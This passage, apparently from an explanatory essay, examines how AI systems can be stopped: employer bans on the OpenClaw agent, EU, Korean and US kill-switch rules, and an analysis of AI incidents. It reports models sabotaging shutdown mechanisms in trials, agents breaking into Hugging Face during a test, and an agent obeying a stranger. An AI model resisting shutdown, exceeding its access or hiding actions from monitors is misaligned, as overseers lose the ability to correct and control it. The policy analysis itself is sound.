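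China's restrictions followed in March and went further. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to tell their superiors if they had already installed related apps, for checks and possible removal. Certain employees, including some at state-run banks and government agencies, were also forbidden to install it on personal phones that used the company's network. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the notices, only some of whom mentioned the rule about phones.

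Though none of these employers is known to have cited harm that an agent had already done on the company's machines, they seem to have acted on a general worry about security. That was reasonable in early 2026, because OpenClaw was only a few months old and few employees could have depended on it for their work. In terms of the rule for a suspected fault, the possible harm was large and the lost work was small. That balance changes as people come to rely on these agents, so such a ban should have a review date.

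No such date is public for any of the bans, and there seems to be no public report of an employer lifting one. It is also unclear whether the bans allow exceptions. The Meta executive spoke of usual work laptops, so a spare machine might be allowed, and the accounts of the Chinese notices mention no exceptions.

Most of the employers' measures, such as bans on installing a program, were also instructions that employees could ignore rather than cut-offs in the sense used here. Removing the program from an office computer is a cut-off, but it doesn't cancel a mailbox token that the agent has already copied elsewhere. The phone rule depends even more on cooperation, since the employer usually can't see what is installed on a phone it doesn't manage. A rule about work laptops wouldn't have helped Summer Yue, also at Meta, if the Mac mini that ran her agent was her own.

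### Four questions about any stop

The bans settled who was in charge, but left open what evidence would justify stopping an agent or letting it back. Perez argues that a law on stopping AI has to answer four questions:

- What is it possible to stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, check or dispute a stop?

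He calls these technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing.

The escalator, his simplest case, has easy answers to all four, because anyone may press the button and the danger is plain to see. Even so, people sometimes fail to press it. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause is also a mistake, because the sudden stop can injure riders.

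A chemical plant needs different rules because stopping it abruptly can cause the leak that the stop was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a set order, and their knowledge counts for more than a bystander's.

The people who can tell that something is wrong with the laptop assistant often can't cut it off. The client knows that a reply is strange but can't stop the next one. The mail company could stop it in a second, but has no way to know that the price in the message is wrong. Somebody has to send the company the evidence, and the company then has to decide whether to believe a stranger's complaint about one of its customers.

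A legal right to stop an agent doesn't make the agent obey, either. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. Some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of runs. Most became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above the user's. Agents can also obey someone with no authority, like the one that shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's name. Perez therefore wants the authority to rest on controls the agent can't change and a reliable check on who is giving the order.

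### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez examined some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Two language models from rival companies independently coded each incident under a protocol he had fixed in advance. They recorded whether anything stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nobody did, whether it could have been stopped. In about 970 of the 1,213 incidents he kept for the analysis, or roughly 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system.

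Where a stop seemed feasible but hadn't happened, what was missing depended on the harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and agentic systems, the technical means were mostly missing.

Stops were more common when the system was more autonomous. This is consistent with the finding about missing technical means, which concerns only the incidents that nobody stopped. Harm from a self-driving car may be easier to notice than harm from a biased score, which could explain the difference. The difference doesn't show that greater autonomy makes a system easier to stop.

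The 80 per cent figure also needs some care, because the database holds only publicly reported incidents. If a company withdrew an agent's access and no reporter heard about it, the incident may be counted as one without a stop. Sometimes there is little left to stop, as when somebody makes one deepfake and posts it. Using two coding models guards against the quirks of either one, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. It is also hard to judge from a news story whether a stop was feasible.

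The split between law and technology is more useful here than the total. The laptop's owner already has the right to cut the assistant off, so they would gain little from a new legal power and much more from a tested way of doing it. Hugging Face, as an outsider, could defend its own systems against OpenAI's agents, but it had no control over the systems the agents were running on.

### The rules in Europe and Korea

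The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for a stop. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. Whether a system is legally high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and screening job applicants is one purpose that qualifies. The company that provides the system must build in the ability to stop it, and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, must make sure someone oversees it.

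Article 26(5) adds a duty to use that ability. If a deployer has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

These articles are law, but companies don't have to follow them yet. The EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

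Perez objects that the Act requires a button but doesn't specify who may order its use, on what evidence, or when the system may run again. He also doubts that a person standing by to press it will do so reliably. People stop paying attention when they watch a process in which they almost never have to intervene, and many defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Legal scholars call someone in that position a "liability sponge" because they take the blame without having real control.

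South Korea has a more direct provision in Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. According to Perez, it operates only when a government agency requests it, so users can't trigger it themselves.

These two are among the stronger examples. Perez surveyed forty laws and policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep, or when the system may resume. The last gap matters for device access because a company that has suspended an agent under Article 26(5) would have to decide for itself what counts as fixed, and a cautious legal department may find it easiest to put off that decision indefinitely.

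### Two American bills

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Executive Order 14409, published in June 2026, discusses the risks of advanced AI but doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Perez found no AI-specific legal instrument in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Two bills from 2026 would change that in different ways.

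Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after a serious incident. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that, as Kennedy described it, companies would have to build the switch but would decide when to use it.

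| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Companies that offer a model online, if its computing cost more than $100 million and it earned them at least $500 million last year | Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States |
| Who decides on a stop | The company, or Homeland Security after a covered incident | The company |
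| Measures | Slowing the model, disabling one ability, suspending accounts, moving users to a backup, full shutdown | An emergency shut-off |
| Review of a government order | By the Secretary, then by a federal appeals court | None needed, since the government can't give one |
| Progress | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to committee | Blocked in September 2026 |

The Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of covered incident:

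- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill's wording is broader than the description in Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, which presents the power as one for deployed models that cause catastrophic harm. Only the item on deaths and damage sets a minimum amount of harm, so an agent that changes its own safety restrictions without permission could qualify even if nobody gets hurt. But the wording excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI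 agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when they reached the open internet, but the bill doesn't settle the point, even though that intrusion was a large part of the reason for introducing it.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would notify its users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would check. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill requires the Secretary only to consider imposing most of the graded measures, so they are less certain than the table may suggest.

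A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the appeals court within 60 days of the order. Users have no such right, though they may lose more than the company. There is also no provision for ending an order once somebody has fixed the problem.

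Neither bill has got far. The US House of Representatives lists the Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Paul thought an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for "drug prescription analysis". Instead, he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused and called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

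The objection stopped the shortcut and wasn't a vote on the bill itself. But the day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators of both parties expected no AI legislation to move soon. Neither bill seems to have received a vote by December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

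### Would any of this reach a private computer?

If the laptop assistant is sending private data to strangers and the owner refuses to act, none of these laws would let an official disconnect it from the owner's mailbox.

The EU's duties fall on providers and on people who use AI in their work. They exempt individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, and an assistant that answers household mail probably isn't high-risk anyway. A self-employed owner who used the same assistant to screen job applicants could be a deployer, and would then have to suspend it if it seemed dangerous. Korea's provision applies to services, so it might stop the service that supplies the model, but it doesn't provide a way to remove a program from someone's laptop.

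The Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who runs or offers a covered system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Act could still affect the owner indirectly, because a covered company must be able to suspend a particular account or user. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order the company to stop serving the owner. The assistant would get no more answers from the company's model, but it would keep its credentials, and the harness could switch to a model from a company the order didn't mention.

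If the model runs on the laptop itself, there is no online service to suspend. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. The bill applies to companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", so it might not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download. The Secretary could revise the definitions, taking account of how developers release their weights, but no revision would recall the copies people already have. The maintainers of a free harness such as OpenClaw would be exempt unless they earned $500 million a year from a covered model.

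Kennedy's bill would give a switch to whoever sells the model. Using it could again cut an assistant off from its model but leave its access to the device intact.

Speed is also a problem. Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary would have to consult two other officials before giving an order. Public powers like these suit faults that affect very many devices at once, such as when a widely used model stops following its users' instructions. When only one assistant is faulty, the owner and the companies that hold its accounts will nearly always act faster.

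### The argument over public emergency powers

Supporters of such powers say companies shouldn't be the only ones able to stop their own models. A company loses money when it suspends a popular model, while much of the harm from the model may fall on people who never chose to use it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite the OpenAI test as evidence that safety can't rest on voluntary commitments alone. In August 2026, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quoted him as saying that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

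A less obvious argument is that governments will intervene anyway, using powers designed for something else. The order that led to Fable 5's withdrawal was an export-control measure that the government never published. Perez adds that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although the arrangement was formally voluntary. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its treatment of new models. The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) called that oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque. A statute could at least define the trigger, require a report to Congress and let the company go to court, as the Kill Switch Act would. But that bill leaves the export-control powers in place, so an administration that disliked its conditions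 could use those powers instead.

The same history is also the best argument for caution. If officials have already acted without publishing their reasons, they might misuse a larger power. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a crime or a breach of the company's terms of service. An emergency order can include such a suspension. The order must follow a covered incident and be proportionate to it, which limits the risk of misuse. But a government could still try to use an incident in one place to cut off a critic somewhere else, and the critic would have no right of appeal under the bill.

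An honest mistake could also be very expensive. Suppose the Secretary wrongly shuts down a model with 200 million users, each of whom loses help worth $1 a day. If the company asks for reconsideration at once and waits the full five days for an answer, the users lose $1 billion in total, ten times the bill's threshold for a covered incident. The $1 figure is invented, but even a loss of ten cents a day would reach the threshold.

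The loss would most affect people who depend on the model. Lieu and Moran evidently considered this, since their bill mentions backup systems, earlier versions of a model and the danger to critical infrastructure. But a backup helps only if someone has tested it beforehand, and an earlier version may share the fault. Disabling a single ability, such as using tools on people's devices, would often be better because users could still ask the model questions. Officials could order that under the provision on disabling a single ability, if the Secretary made it a requirement.

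A switch that can disconnect millions of people is also attractive to attackers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that Homeland Security would get no direct access to company servers and no universal switch, so an intruder in the department's network couldn't cut off an AI directly. An attacker could still forge an order or break into the controls each company would have to maintain. Because a company must obey as soon as practicable and faces heavy fines for refusing, its staff might hesitate to question a convincing forgery. They could reduce the risk by calling the department back on a number they already had and requiring two people to approve any large cut-off.

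Perez accepts that a government can stop too much as well as too little, but still favours a public emergency power. He would apply it to AI infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services. He would also give authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. That right seems at least as important as the power itself, since outsiders had no finding to examine when the government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5. Emergency orders could expire after a few days unless officials published their evidence and renewed them. This would meet several of the objections, though no one has tried such a rule on an AI system.
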